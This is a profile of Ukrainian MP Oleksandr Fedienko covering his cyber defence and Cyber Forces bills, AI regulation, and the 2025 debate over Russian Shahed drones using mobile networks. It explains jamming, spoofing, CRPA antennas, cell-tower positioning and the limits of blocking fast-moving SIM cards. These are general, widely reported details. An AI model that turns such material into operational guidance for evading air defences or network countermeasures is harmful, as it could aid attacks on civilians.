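# Oleksandr Fedienko on drones, military AI and Ukrainian technology law

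## Fedienko's career and his posts in parliament

Oleksandr Pavlovych Fedienko (Олександр Федієнко, also spelt Fediienko, Fediyenko and Fediienco) is a Ukrainian politician who has sat in the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, since 2019. He belongs to Servant of the People, the party of President Volodymyr Zelensky. Before entering politics he chaired the trade association of Ukraine's internet providers. He is now a member of the Rada Committee on National Security, Defence and Intelligence (the National Security Committee) and heads its subcommittee on cyberspace security, government communications and cryptographic protection of information. Since 2024 he has worked on cyber defence laws, spoken publicly about Russian drones that use Ukrainian mobile networks, and sponsored bill 13140 on the military and civilian use of radio emissions.

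### The internet industry

The Internet Association of Ukraine (InAU) represents companies that sell internet access. When the Council of Europe compiled its profile *INAU UA*, the association had 129 full and 61 associate members, mostly the large and active firms, while Ukraine's register of telecommunications operators held about 5,000 businesses. The association ran a yearly forum on internet governance and commented on draft laws, including a package meant to bring Ukraine closer to the Budapest Convention, the international treaty on cybercrime. Its chairman therefore spent part of his time arguing with the state about what networks could do.

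One such argument came in May 2017, when President Petro Poroshenko banned Ukrainian providers from giving access to the Russian services VKontakte, Odnoklassniki, Mail.ru and Yandex. According to *InAU*, Fedienko, speaking as chairman, told the Ukrainian News Agency that providers lacked the technical means to fully enforce the ban. A provider can refuse to look up a site's name or drop traffic to its address, but sites change addresses, and users can route their traffic through a server abroad. Providers also had a commercial reason to stress this difficulty, since they would have had to pay for the filtering equipment.

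This background gives some weight to Fedienko's later statements on drones, mainly where they concern mobile networks. He spoke for network operators for years, so he can be expected to know how a SIM card registers with a base station and what an operator can see or switch off. His background is much weaker evidence that he understands warheads, airframes or the software that recognises a target in a camera image.

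### From digital policy to national security

Fedienko's first parliamentary post followed from his profession. The Verkhovna Rada's *Prep group frames Rada committees' front office*, dated 28 August 2019, lists him as one of two proposed deputy heads of the Digital Transformation Committee, which handles digital policy and telecommunications. Mykhailo Kriachko, from Fedienko's party, was proposed as head, and Kira Rudyk, from the opposition party Holos, as first deputy head. The Rada elected the leaders and members of its committees the next day with 299 votes, according to the transport news portal CFTS in *Members of parliamentary committee on transport and infrastructure approved*.

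He kept the post for a little over three years. On 6 October 2022, about seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion, the Rada moved Fedienko and four other deputies to the National Security Committee, according to *The Verkhovna Rada updated the composition of the national security, defence*, by the anti-corruption group NAKO. The resolution received 228 votes, two more than it needed. Yehor Cherniev, the other deputy head from 2019, also moved and became deputy chairman there. Six days later, Kriachko opened a meeting of the Digital Transformation Committee by thanking both men and a third colleague for three years of work, according to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript, *Стенограма засідання Комітету з питань цифрової трансформації* (2022). By then Serhii Shtepa and Viktoriia Podhorna were that committee's deputy heads.

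Some profiles still connect Fedienko with the digital committee, but he was not among the members called to vote on the agenda at its meeting of 12 January 2026. According to the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026), Kriachko, who still leads the committee, called seven colleagues by name. Together with Kriachko they make eight, the number of members given in the Verkhovna Rada's list of committees. Kriachko also chaired a session with the new digital minister on 20 August 2026, according to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript. Rudyk, still first deputy head, had presided in July.

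Fedienko's own committee is larger, with 20 members. A February 2024 statement on cyber attacks by the Verkhovna Rada's press service, *Oleksandr Fediienko*, describes him as a member. He signed a letter about bill 13140 (Федієнко, *Щодо висновку ГНЕУ до ЗП 13140*) as head of the cyberspace subcommittee. He wrote it after parliament's expert department had reviewed the bill in September 2025. His author page at the news site Liga, *Oleksandr Fediienco*, shortens the title to head of the subcommittee on cybersecurity.

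The change of committee also affects what he can do about artificial intelligence. After he left the Digital Transformation Committee, the Rada added AI to its remit with 287 votes, the Ukrainian News Agency reported in *Rada decides to deal with AI*. A general law on AI would normally go to that committee first. Fedienko deals with AI through defence, as a component of weapons and cyber operations.

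### Shahed drones and electronic warfare

A Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that crashes into its target and explodes. Russia has launched Shaheds at Ukraine since the autumn of 2022 and now builds them under the name Geran. The most common type, the Shahed-136, is a triangular aircraft about three and a half metres long, with a small piston engine that drives a propeller at the back. It is much slower than a cruise missile, but cheap enough for Russia to send hundreds in a night. In the basic version, the crew enters the coordinates of a fixed target before launch, and an autopilot follows the route by satellite navigation. If the satellite signal is lost, an inertial unit estimates position from the aircraft's accelerations and turns, but its error grows the longer the signal is missing.

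Electronic warfare, or EW, is the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or detect an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. A modest transmitter can jam satellite navigation, because the signals come from some 20,000 kilometres up and are extremely weak when they reach the ground. Spoofing uses a more elaborate transmitter to imitate the satellites, so that the receiver calculates a false position. Detection requires only receivers that pick up whatever the drone itself transmits. Jamming can also disrupt the defender's own drones and military radios, as well as civilian phones nearby. Regulating it means deciding who may transmit, on which frequencies and when, which telecommunications law has done for decades.

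### How a bill passes, and what a subcommittee head can do

The Constitution lets the President, the Cabinet of Ministers and any individual deputy introduce a bill. In a typical example, the cover letter that the Verkhovna Rada published with bill 13140 cites Article 93 of the Constitution and Article 89 of the Rada's Rules of Procedure, and names Fedienko as the deputy who will present the bill in the chamber. The letter comes with a three-page draft law, a four-page explanatory note and a ten-page table that sets the present wording of each law beside the proposed wording.

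The Rada's leadership then assigns the bill to a lead committee. Other committees may send opinions, parliament's expert department reviews the bill, and rival deputies can file an alternative. The lead committee recommends what the chamber should do. At first reading, deputies vote on the general idea and adopt the text "as a basis". They then submit amendments, which the lead committee accepts or rejects one by one before returning the revised text. At second reading, the chamber settles the disputed amendments and votes on the whole bill, though it can order a third reading if the text still needs work. It can also pass a simple bill at both readings in a single vote.

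A bill needs 226 votes at each reading, a majority of parliament's 450 constitutional seats, regardless of how many deputies are present or in office. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Bill 11290, on a national system for responding to cyber incidents, fell short of 226 votes on 12 March 2025. dev.ua's *Lawmaker Fedienko proposes outsourcing the issue of cyber defense from the state* covers Fedienko's irritated reaction.

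Once a bill passes, the Speaker signs it and sends it to the President, who has fifteen days to sign it or return it with proposals. The Rada can override a refusal with 300 votes, two thirds of its seats.

A subcommittee works early in this sequence, and its head has more influence than power. The Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026) shows the routine at the digital committee's meeting of 14 July 2026, which considered two competing bills on humanitarian demining. Podhorna, reporting within her subcommittee's remit, said that the alternative bill, 15108-1, did not yet fit existing laws on public registers and information protection, and she proposed an opinion to that effect. The committee adopted the opinion with six votes and sent it to the National Security Committee, which had the lead on the bills and did not have to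 follow the advice.

Fedienko has the same kind of role inside a committee that leads on defence bills, so his subcommittee's advice reaches the lead committee more directly. He can assemble experts, prepare a draft or an opinion and argue for it. For instance, he told Ukrinform in *MP* that a working group attached to the committee produced the bill on military cyber forces with the Defence Ministry, the General Staff and the intelligence services. He cannot send a bill to the chamber on his own or give orders to a ministry. In his letter on bill 13140, he forwards an expert group's answer to criticism of the bill and asks the committee's chairman, Oleksandr Zavitnevych, to take it into account.

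Committees control these posts: they create their subcommittees, elect the heads and define the remits. In October 2022 the digital committee used these powers to replace its whole structure in one vote. Volodymyr Ariev, an opposition member, voted against. He complained that the leadership had presented members with a finished distribution of posts instead of first asking for their wishes.

Fedienko now has to take bills on telecommunications, his original subject, to his former colleagues on the Digital Transformation Committee. In May 2025 he and other deputies registered bill 13264, which would amend one article of the law on electronic communications, and that committee had the lead on it. Its agenda for 7 October 2025, the Verkhovna Rada's *Порядок денний засідання Комітету з питань цифрової трансформації* (2025), allotted ten minutes to the bill, with Fedienko to present it as the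 sponsor and Shtepa to report for the committee.

### The 2026 dispute over the telecoms regulator

Fedienko has been quarrelling with the national regulator for electronic communications, radio spectrum and postal services (NKEK in Ukrainian). The regulator sets rules for operators and internet providers and has a say in who uses which radio frequencies. In September 2026 the quarrel extended to who should sit on the regulator.

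Fedienko asked the government to tell him in good time when a competition commission would meet to select candidates for membership of the regulator, so that he could attend as a deputy. The fullest account is InternetUA's *НКЕК боїться присутності Федієнка на обговореннях в Кабміні* ("NKEK fears Fedienko's presence at discussions in the Cabinet", 2026). Officials first replied that the Secretariat of the Cabinet of Ministers had received no information about any meeting. After he wrote again, they told him that the commission would first meet on 4 September at 14:30. The message reached him about two and a half hours before the start.

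InternetUA, a technology news site, openly takes his side and treats the short notice as part of a pattern. The facts it reports support a narrower complaint, because the late notice came from the government's side and nothing in the account connects the regulator with it, despite the headline. The Secretariat's first reply may have been evasive, or it may have been true that day if the commission had not yet set a date. InternetUA doesn't report whether Fedienko got to the meeting or which legal provision, if any, required longer notice. Neither the regulator nor the Cabinet appears to have answered him publicly, so the only official response available is the Secretariat's reply, as relayed by a sympathetic outlet.

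Fedienko clashed with the regulator twice more before the end of the year. The first dispute was over a questionnaire that asked operators about fibre lines, network nodes, data centres and the links between companies. The regulator said it was analysing the wholesale market for leased capacity, and a market study does need to establish who owns what. Сизов reported that Fedienko objected because he worried that, in a country whose networks Russia attacks, a collection of such data would itself be a target. Three weeks later, Сизов (2026) reported in *Федієнко вимагає перевірити професійну спроможність НКЕК, бо регулятор не може пояснити* on a dispute over blocking websites at the request of the State Tax Service. Fedienko had asked the regulator how it checks that providers block the right sites and restore access after a mistake. By his account, the regulator replied in a long letter that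 it had no separate method for such checks and that its electronic platform was still being set up. It also gave legal reasons why it did not have to answer some of his questions.

On website blocking, Fedienko repeated the argument he had made for the providers in 2017, that the state was ordering something without a reliable technical means of carrying it out. This time he demanded a review of the regulator's competence and said he would appeal to the Prime Minister and the responsible Rada committee. The committee responsible for telecommunications is the Digital Transformation Committee, where he no longer has a vote.

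## Cyber defence and AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

### The February 2024 assessment

In February 2024 Fedienko said in a statement published by the Verkhovna Rada that Ukrainian specialists were repelling every cyberattack. He also said that Ukraine was among the ten countries that best protect their state registers, the official databases of such things as property and companies. He cited international rankings without naming one. Such rankings mostly count laws, agencies and plans, and a country can have all of these and still run a register badly. Fedienko considered critical infrastructure and state information resources "sufficiently protected", but added that he could speak only for "the state segment". His assessment therefore did not cover private companies such as Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, where an attack two months earlier had cut off millions of customers.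 He also described cyber defence as a race in which attackers keep devising new methods.

Ten months later Russia attacked the registers of the Ministry of Justice, which belong to the segment he had vouched for. Yarmolenko and Gusiev (2025), in *The state is reforming cyber defense after a large-scale hack*, describe the attack as effective. The ministry audited the state enterprise responsible for the registers and dismissed its head. In late March 2025 hackers attacked Ukrzaliznytsia, the state railway, and tried to disrupt its timetable, according to the Parliamentary Centre's *Parliament in Times of War* (2025). Ukraine did better at recovering from attacks than at preventing them. The core registers were back online within a week of major attacks, according to United24 Media's opinion article *Inside Ukraine's New Digital Defense Strategy to Counter Russian Cyber Onslaught*, but that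 timing does not cover the other registers.

The statistics are mixed too. CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, counted 70 percent more incidents in 2024 than in 2023. *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, a review of the national cybersecurity system by the National Security and Defence Council (РНБО), reported a steep fall in the most serious incidents in 2025. The council's own cybersecurity centre coordinates that system, so the council was partly assessing its own work. The review also found that Russian groups had moved from mass destructive attacks to staying hidden for long periods inside the networks of government bodies, defence companies and drone developers. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a change of method. The attackers had also begun to build large language models into malware, which can then write new code while it runs.

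### How bill 11290 works

In 2024 Fedienko was counting on an older bill, 8087, to put a cybersecurity specialist in every government agency, create a platform for sharing incident data and allow checks on suppliers. Bill 11290, co-authored by Fedienko and introduced that May, has the same aims. It amends several laws, and its main effect is to define who does what when somebody attacks a state system or critical infrastructure.

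The owner of the system must first report the incident to the response team for its sector or region. These teams work with CERT-UA, which belongs to the State Special Communications Service, the agency that protects government communications and information. The Service runs the platform for exchanging data about attacks and sets the reporting forms, so that a method used against one ministry can be recognised at another. The police investigate crimes, and the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) deals with espionage, terrorism and sabotage. Authorised agencies can order the owner to take specific steps and report back. In a crisis, a centre under the National Security and Defence Council coordinates the response through a standing joint group. Private response teams can also take part.

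Other provisions apply before any attack. Each state body must have a cyber defence unit and a head of cyber defence, who may not also run digital transformation, since that person may want to launch a new service quickly when security requires a delay. The bill also drops the requirement for a "comprehensive information protection system", a fixed package of safeguards that the state had to certify. System owners instead choose safeguards according to risk, using standard security profiles, and keep them up to date while the system runs. Most owners can declare that their systems meet the requirements, but systems with secret information still need approval. Operators of critical infrastructure assess themselves every year and bring in an outside assessor at least every two years.

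At first reading, the draft restricted access to information about cyber attacks in general, and critics accused the authorities of planning to hide attacks. The final version restricts only information about an attack's nature and technical characteristics. Fedienko told Babel, the news site that published Yarmolenko and Gusiev's article, that the law in fact obliges agencies to disclose information.

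Vitalii Deyneha, a former deputy defence minister for digitalisation, objected to the new powers of the State Special Communications Service. He argued that the Service would gain influence over the Defence Ministry and the army and force them to handle restricted information on expensive, outdated equipment. Fedienko replied that the Service approves heads of cyber defence except in the ministry, the General Staff, the police, the SBU, the intelligence agencies, the National Bank and the Foreign Ministry. He also said the equipment requirement covers only state secrets and existed before the bill.

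The list of exempt bodies answers Deyneha's objection about appointments. His wider complaint has more merit, because the National Security and Defence Council (РНБО) also found that the changes had turned the Service from mainly a regulator into an operational manager of national cyber defence. The Service's reputation had also suffered when its then head came under suspicion of embezzling 60 million hryvnias at the end of 2023. Babel's military sources said that headquarters staff often handle restricted information on ordinary computers, while special units use protected machines for state secrets. That fits Fedienko's account of the rules, although much still depends on how the ministry classifies a document.

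### The failed vote and the outsourcing proposal

When parliament failed to pass the bill on 12 March 2025, Fedienko blamed "political and democratic issues" rather than technical objections. According to dev.ua, he told the Kyiv International Cybersecurity Forum that in five years parliament had not understood what cybersecurity was. Deputies understood land and water, he said, but digital security was "a dark forest for them". He called the state a "bad manager" of cybersecurity and said it should outsource a significant part of its cyber defence functions because private companies were already more systematic.

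Parliament's later votes fit the first of his two explanations better than the second. The bill went back for a repeat second reading and passed on 27 March with 240 votes, 14 more than it needed. Deputies are unlikely to have learned much about cybersecurity in fifteen days, but the bill was a condition of the Ukraine Facility, the European Union's €50 billion programme of aid in exchange for reforms, with a deadline at the end of that month. A later vote offers some evidence of indifference. LB.ua's *Рада провалила голосування за законопроєкт про заборону ворожих програмних продуктів* (2026) reported that bill 13505, which would ban hostile software, got only 195 votes at first reading on 30 June 2026. But deputies may also have withheld their votes because they opposed the bill or were quarrelling over something else.

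There is a reasonable case for outsourcing. Private companies own much of Ukraine's critical information infrastructure and already have to defend it. They also pay better, and РНБО names the gap between state and market salaries as a cause of the public sector's lasting staff shortage. A ministry that cannot hire analysts for a night shift could buy monitoring from a firm that already employs them. The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve, open to Ukraine since June 2026, also relies on vetted private companies to contain large attacks and restore systems, according to BlackSeaNews's *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС* (2026). The attack on the Justice Ministry's registers also gave Fedienko a fresh example of poor state management.

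The objections to outsourcing are mostly about control. A contractor with access to many government systems would be a valuable target, and one break-in could expose them all. An agency would still have to hire people with enough expertise to choose a supplier and notice bad work. The National Security and Defence Council (РНБО) found that Ukraine lacks auditors and security managers, and that checks on suppliers would require agencies to rebuild their purchasing procedures. It also found the penalties for breaking cybersecurity rules too weak to deter anyone, so contracts would have to set stronger ones. The Parliamentary Centre sees states taking responsibility back from the private sector. The attack on Kyivstar, a private telecom operator, also showed that private management does not guarantee security.

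dev.ua's account does not list the functions Fedienko meant, and much depends on which they were. Monitoring, testing and recovery are easy to buy, and some of the internet companies he used to represent might sell these services. Criminal investigation, counter-intelligence and binding orders to other agencies are state powers, and a company could at most assist with them.

The law that parliament passed lets private teams take part in incident response and outside firms in assessment, but it keeps coordination with the state and gives a state agency more power. Fedienko nevertheless called its passage "a historic event", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to establish national cyberattack response system*. The President then signed it, as dev.ua's *The President signed a bill* reported, and it became Law 4336-IX. A separate draft law on public-private cooperation in cybersecurity has since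 reached parliament. It would provide a legal basis for data sharing and joint defence, which is less than Fedienko proposed.

Law 4336-IX has taken longer to implement. The government adopted nine implementing resolutions between October and December 2025, covering incident response, the appointment of heads of cyber defence, the search for vulnerabilities and state inspections. In early 2026, the National Security and Defence Council (РНБО) still found that incident classification, reporting forms and exchange platforms needed more work, although owners already had a duty to report incidents.

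### The Cyber Forces bill

Law 4336-IX mainly covers the defence of systems. Bill 12349, registered on 19 December 2024, would create the Cyber Forces, a branch of the Armed Forces that would also carry out attacks. A new military command would report directly to the Commander-in-Chief and have its own units, training institutions, laboratories and test ranges. Its tasks would include military cyber operations, protecting the defence forces' networks, and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum (electronic warfare).

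Civilian specialists could join a cyber reserve through professional selection and serve for limited periods without automatically becoming soldiers. Smorodskaya (2026), in *Высокие зарплаты и серьезные задачи*, a summary of the text prepared for second reading, adds that reservists could work from anywhere in the world if the command and the technology allowed it. The arrangement is meant for people the army could not recruit full-time. It also raises a legal difficulty, because under the laws of war civilians who take a direct part in hostilities can lose protection from attack while they do so.

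Higher pay and bonuses are the other means of recruitment. Staff who plan and carry out cyber defence would get 1.8 times the basic salary of soldiers in equivalent posts. They could also earn a one-off bonus of up to 1.33 million hryvnias for a strategic operation to prevent Russian aggression, and 332,800 for operations against military targets or in support of allies. Commanders could award 83,200 at their own discretion. The bonuses depend on success, which is hard to verify when an operation is secret and its effects are inside an enemy's network.

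Ukrinform's *Parliament approves creation of Ukraine's military Cyber Forces* names Fedienko as the bill's author, though he credits a working group. Although his committee had recommended the bill, he told Ukrinform before the first vote that it was too early to speak of imminent adoption, because parliament's legal and expert departments still had to review the text and might comment on it. He also pointed out that two successive national cyber strategies had provided for such forces, and that the government never submitted a bill under the earlier one.

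His main argument for the Cyber Forces is that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, needs other means of deterrence. He correctly noted that NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of warfare in 2016, but he went too far in adding that cyber attacks had been equated with nuclear weapons as an element of deterrence. NATO treats a serious cyber attack as a possible ground for collective defence, which does not put it on a level with a nuclear strike. The comparison is also weak because a nuclear threat works when everyone can see the weapon and knows what it does, whereas a state that reveals how it can enter a network invites the enemy to fix the weakness. Russia is already attacking, so the better argument for the Cyber Forces is the damage they could do during the war.

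Fedienko made the nuclear comparison again on 9 October 2025, when the bill came to first reading, according to Espreso's *Ukrainian parliament passes law establishing Cyber Forces* (2025). Despite that headline, the 255 votes in favour adopted the text only as a basis, not as law. On 26 February 2026 the General Staff announced that the committee, the Defence Ministry and military intelligence had helped it finalise the text for second reading, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading* (2026). In June parliament's staff also said the bill was ready.

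The bill has been stalled ever since. On 10 November 2026 Viktor Taran, a serviceman, complained in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* ("Ukraine's cyber troops are fighting without a law") that it was still stuck, while parliament had just given first-reading approval to Space Forces that do not yet exist. He wrote that Ukraine's cyber units had been conducting offensive operations since February 2022 and had cost Russia $220 million in direct losses in 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, but if it is even roughly right, the units can fight without the law, though they lack a clear legal status, the reserve and the bonuses.

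Fedienko also expects the law to improve coordination. In remarks that BlackSeaNews reported in June 2026, he said that Ukrainian institutions sometimes compete with one another in cyberspace instead of countering the enemy, and that a single command would synchronise their operations. That should work inside the Armed Forces, but the SBU does not answer to the Commander-in-Chief, and Law 4336-IX has already put the National Security and Defence Council's centre in charge of coordinating strategic cyber operations. Unless the final text settles which body prevails, the new command could end up competing with the existing institutions.

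### AI regulation

Resolution 12350 added AI to the remit of parliament's Digital Transformation Committee. The Ukrainian News Agency reported that it also replaced "telecommunications" with "electronic communications" in the remit, to match a newer law. The resolution places no duties on anyone who builds or uses AI.

Ukraine still has no general AI law. In June 2024 the Ministry of Digital Transformation published a white paper for consultation, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (2024), which proposes an approach to regulation but is not a formal policy document. By March 2026 Ukraine was gradually moving from "soft law", meaning guidance and voluntary commitments, to a national law in line with the European Union's AI Act, according to *Introduction of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies into the work process* (2026), by the Verkhovna Rada's Research Service. By then the Research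 Service had drawn up rules for its own use of AI.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to risk. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Ukrainian law with the same exemption would not cover the AI guidance in attack drones or most other AI that comes before Fedienko's committee.

Three deputies from Fedienko's party, Serhii Kuzminykh, Olena Kryvoruchkina and Heorhii Mazurashu, have proposed a narrower measure that would amend the Criminal Code's article on fraud to cover the use of AI, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine wants to criminalize fraud using AI and deepfakes*. The Ministry of Digital Transformation has an expert advisory committee with separate subgroups for AI regulation and for defence and security, but the membership list in the ministry's *AI Committee* does not include Fedienko.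 He has no known bill, amendment or public statement on AI regulation. The Ukrainian News Agency's report on resolution 12350 gives only the total vote, so it does not show how he voted.

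## Shahed drones, mobile networks and AI guidance, 2025 to 2026

### The Economist's report and what Fedienko added

On 25 May 2025 The Economist reported that Russia had a new way to control its Shahed drones. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Secret note reveals Russia using Telegram bots to control drones attacking Ukraine*, the magazine's sources were Ukrainian engineers, who described a note hidden inside one drone, possibly by a "sympathetic Russian engineer". The note indicated that Telegram bots (automated accounts) passed flight data and live video to human operators. The magazine also reported that the newest drones used AI and Ukraine's own internet networks, which made them less vulnerable to jamming. On the night of 26 May Russia launched about 355 Shahed-type drones and decoys, its largest drone attack of the war up to then.

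Fedienko shared the report in a Facebook post. His remarks quoted in dev.ua's *"Shaheeds" are no longer jammed by electronic warfare* concern telecommunications and do not mention AI, though the article's claims about AI could easily be mistaken for his. He suggested that the drones somehow "live" inside mobile operators while they fly over Ukraine, using a plastic SIM card, an eSIM or a SIM imitated in software. They could then fly on A-GPS, in which a mobile network helps a receiver find its position. If so, Russia no longer needed expensive CRPA antennas, which protect satellite navigation from jamming. It would also explain why Russia switches off its own mobile networks during Ukrainian attacks. He said of all this, "I don't know if this is true or not", and declined to comment on the note. According to Komersant's *People's deputies against drones* (2025), he saw the internet link mainly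 as a channel for sending a drone information or reading its data, with Telegram as the display.

He also gave a hypothetical example of a message from a drone, which dev.ua printed in *Shaheds with Ukrainian 4G cards on board fly to us*. It lists two hours of fuel, a lost link, a host called "shahed 1" and an importance of "medium", with blanks for height, speed and coordinates. It reads like the automatic alert a network engineer gets when a router fails.

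Fedienko's boldest claim, in 112.ua's *Ukrainian SIM cards in 'Shaheds'*, was that someone could use apps like Telegram to send commands to a drone's autopilot, turn its engine on or off, and change its route or speed. This is true of any drone whose builder has connected the autopilot to the modem, but he gave no evidence that Russia had done so.

### What a modem on a drone can do

A SIM card holds an identity and a secret key. When a drone's modem switches on, it searches for a base station and tries to register, and the network checks the card and accepts or refuses it. Once accepted, the modem has ordinary internet access and can send the drone's position, altitude and speed to a Telegram bot every few seconds, using very little data. The drones' operators then know where each one stopped transmitting, and can work out where Ukrainian air defences are and route the next wave around them.

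Investigators have found many of these devices. Militarnyi's *Russians modified Shahed-136 drones to bypass Ukrainian air defense* describes an early module, a 3D-printed box containing an Alcatel 3G modem, a Ukrainian SIM card and two antennas. It ran on a household power bank and was filled with explosives, probably to destroy the evidence after a crash. The description doesn't suggest a connection to the autopilot, so this module looks like a tracker. By mid-2025 such devices had become standard. Oleksandr Vysikan, a forensic expert, said in Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules* that Russia had been fitting them systematically for four or five months. The first SIM cards came from Kyivstar, later ones from Kazakh providers, and the most recent were unmarked and Russian-made.

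Base stations can also help a drone navigate. Each one broadcasts an identity number, and a drone that carries a list of stations and their coordinates can estimate its position from the signals of several. The estimate may be wrong by hundreds of metres in a town and by kilometres in open country, which is too inaccurate to hit a building but useful for correcting an inertial unit that has drifted under jamming. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, wrote that Shaheds did this by "triangulating off the bearings of mobile phone masts", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia uses SIM cards in attack drones*. A modem can read these broadcasts without registering on the network, so an operator that refuses the SIM card stops the data link but does not prevent the drone from navigating by the stations.

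With A-GPS, the mobile network sends the receiver the satellites' orbits, the time and a rough position so that it can find the satellites faster. The receiver still needs the satellites' signals, which a strong jammer blocks. dev.ua illustrated A-GPS with a phone that keeps its position in a tunnel, but that is location by base station. Fedienko seems to have used the term as loosely.

A CRPA antenna cancels jamming by combining the signals from several elements a few centimetres apart. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and a processor uses these differences to remove the jamming while keeping most of the satellite signal. In theory, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel *n* − 1 jammers in different directions, so one with eight elements can cancel seven. The defender therefore needs more jammers, spread further apart.

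### Beskrestnov's rebuttal

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a military radio specialist known as "Flash", rejected most of The Economist's account within days. "Shaheds do not have AI inside," he said, as translated in The Moscow Times' *War of drones Russia and Ukraine intensify UAV attacks as technologies advance* (2025). He said the drones still used satellite navigation and were still affected by jamming. They carried trackers that reported position, speed and altitude to a Telegram bot over mobile networks, and Ukrainians had found hundreds or thousands of the modems in wreckage. But he said that nobody steered the drones that way and that nobody had found a note. Komersant reported his explanation that jamming had become less effective because Russia was installing new CRPA antennas with 8 to 12 elements. He attributed the drones' greater success to a change of tactics.

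Others backed him on the main points. Andriy Kovalenko, head of the state's Centre for Countering Disinformation, also said the drones had no AI. According to Espreso's *Shahed drones and AI* (2025), the news site Defense Express found no confirmed case of AI components in a Shahed-136 and considered the combination of AI, a modem, a Telegram bot and a live operator technically incoherent. NAKO found no confirmation of remote control in *Remote control of Shaheds and a note from a 'sympathetic Russian engineer'*.

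Sources differ on whether the drones sent video and on how well Ukraine kept them off its networks. NAKO also cited Ukraine's military intelligence, which said that Russia used small Raspberry Pi computers, webcams and 3G or LTE modems to transmit video from drones. Beskrestnov said that Shaheds sent no video over Ukrainian mobile networks. A senior manager at a mobile operator told dev.ua the same in *Inside from a mobile operator*, adding that a drone could at most send short messages over a service channel. Possibly the equipment existed and the networks blocked it. Beskrestnov also said that Ukraine did not let Shaheds work through its networks, whereas the manager said that operators could disconnect most but not all of the SIM cards in advance. After detaining two people for smuggling SIM cards to Russia, the SBU said the cards had improved the drones' communication and navigation.

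Beskrestnov's account of how the Shaheds of May 2025 navigated is the best supported. The Economist was right about the SIM cards and the Telegram bots, and that jamming had become less effective, but CRPA antennas explain the decline in jamming better than AI does. Fedienko was right that the networks needed attention. His inference about antennas was wrong, because Russia was buying more elaborate ones when he thought they might have become pointless. He also took the spoofing of GPS on Ukrainian phones during attacks as a hint that the drones operate inside the mobile networks, but Ukraine would spoof positions just as readily against a drone that navigated by satellite.

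### Cutting data, refusing SIM cards and identifying subscribers

Fedienko's subcommittee discussed countermeasures with the military, the intelligence agencies and mobile operators in early June 2025. The agenda, reproduced in TyKyiv's *Ukraine may introduce mandatory identification of mobile subscribers*, included compulsory identification of all subscribers and temporary shutdowns of mobile communications where drones were flying. According to some headlines, the subcommittee supported identification, but the published text records only a discussion and unspecified "practical steps".

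Fedienko sounded more supportive of shutdowns at some times than at others. In May he told dev.ua that switching off mobile data during attacks was "a matter of time". On 11 June he said there were currently no plans to disrupt communications, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine considers blocking mobile networks during air raids* (2025). The next day he said his working group would consider switching off parts of the network if the military asked for it, according to prm.ua's *The Rada Debates Limiting Mobile Phone Use Amid Shahed Drone Strikes* (2025). These statements are compatible if he expected such a measure but wanted the military to request it. Beskrestnov tried to reassure people, telling dev.ua in *The ability to make calls will definitely remain* that any future restriction would spare voice calls.

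Fedienko wanted mobile subscribers identified "using any available technologies". The activist Serhiy Sternenko had proposed that shops require a passport from anyone buying a SIM card, and others wanted to close Telegram. Fedienko opposed rushing into either measure because neither would "solve the issue systematically". By his figures, more than 80 percent of subscribers were anonymous, which prm.ua put at about 25 million SIM cards. About 40 percent of these anonymous subscribers used their numbers to log in to banking apps. Their banks presumably know who they are, so identification through banks might avoid the need for passport checks in shops, though Fedienko did not name a method.

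Beskrestnov called the passport rule nonsense at the time, because Russia could buy a thousand SIM cards in the names of people in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia already has such a rule, and buyers there evade it by paying homeless people to register cards. The operator's manager told dev.ua that large operators had proposed passport registration to the Ministry of Digital Transformation in 2022, without success. He said it would achieve little unless existing subscribers also had to register, and that many of the cards in drones were foreign ones roaming in Ukraine.

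The manager's account also weakens Fedienko's complaint about the operators. Fedienko said that his committee had held many meetings with them a year earlier and that they were "just sabotaging" because they did not want to buy or analyse anything extra. According to 112.ua, he threatened to change the law without them if they ignored the committee's decisions. The manager said that the military leadership had been working on the problem for more than two years and had already taken many measures. Neither man could disclose much, so it is hard to tell who was right. Kyivstar's public answer did not settle this, because it only ruled out interference with its network through SIM cards. A drone that sends its position using a prepaid card uses the network as a customer would, without interfering with it.

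### Why a speed limit for SIM cards catches trains

The most precise of these proposals is to refuse service to SIM cards that move too fast. Liga's *Ukraine considers restricting mobile Internet in areas targeted by Russian "Shahed" drones* lists it among the working group's ideas. Fedir Venislavskyi, another member of the National Security Committee, told a television channel that operators could detect cards moving at high speed or along unusual routes, and that algorithms to block them already existed. Fedienko had earlier discussed locating and blocking such cards with operators, but he has not publicly proposed a particular speed.

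In an invented example, a SIM card registers at one base station at 02:00 and at another, 15 kilometres away, at 02:05. Its speed is 180 km/h, roughly the cruising speed of a Shahed. A limit of 150 km/h would catch it, but would also catch every passenger on an express train travelling at 160 km/h.

A limit of 170 km/h may not reliably separate train passengers from drones, because the network can identify which station a phone is using but only roughly where the phone is. Over 15 kilometres, a 3-kilometre error could make the train appear to travel at 192 km/h and the drone at 144 km/h. The network would then cut off the passengers and leave the drone connected. Over 60 kilometres, the same error would put the train at 152 to 168 km/h and the drone at 171 to 189 km/h, so the limit would separate them, but the drone needs 20 minutes to fly that far.

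Operators can shorten the wait by checking more than a SIM card's speed. Phones on a train move along the railway with hundreds of others, while a drone's card crosses fields alone and may never have made a call. The operator's manager admitted that the algorithms still sometimes cut off real users near the front because their behaviour looked unusual.

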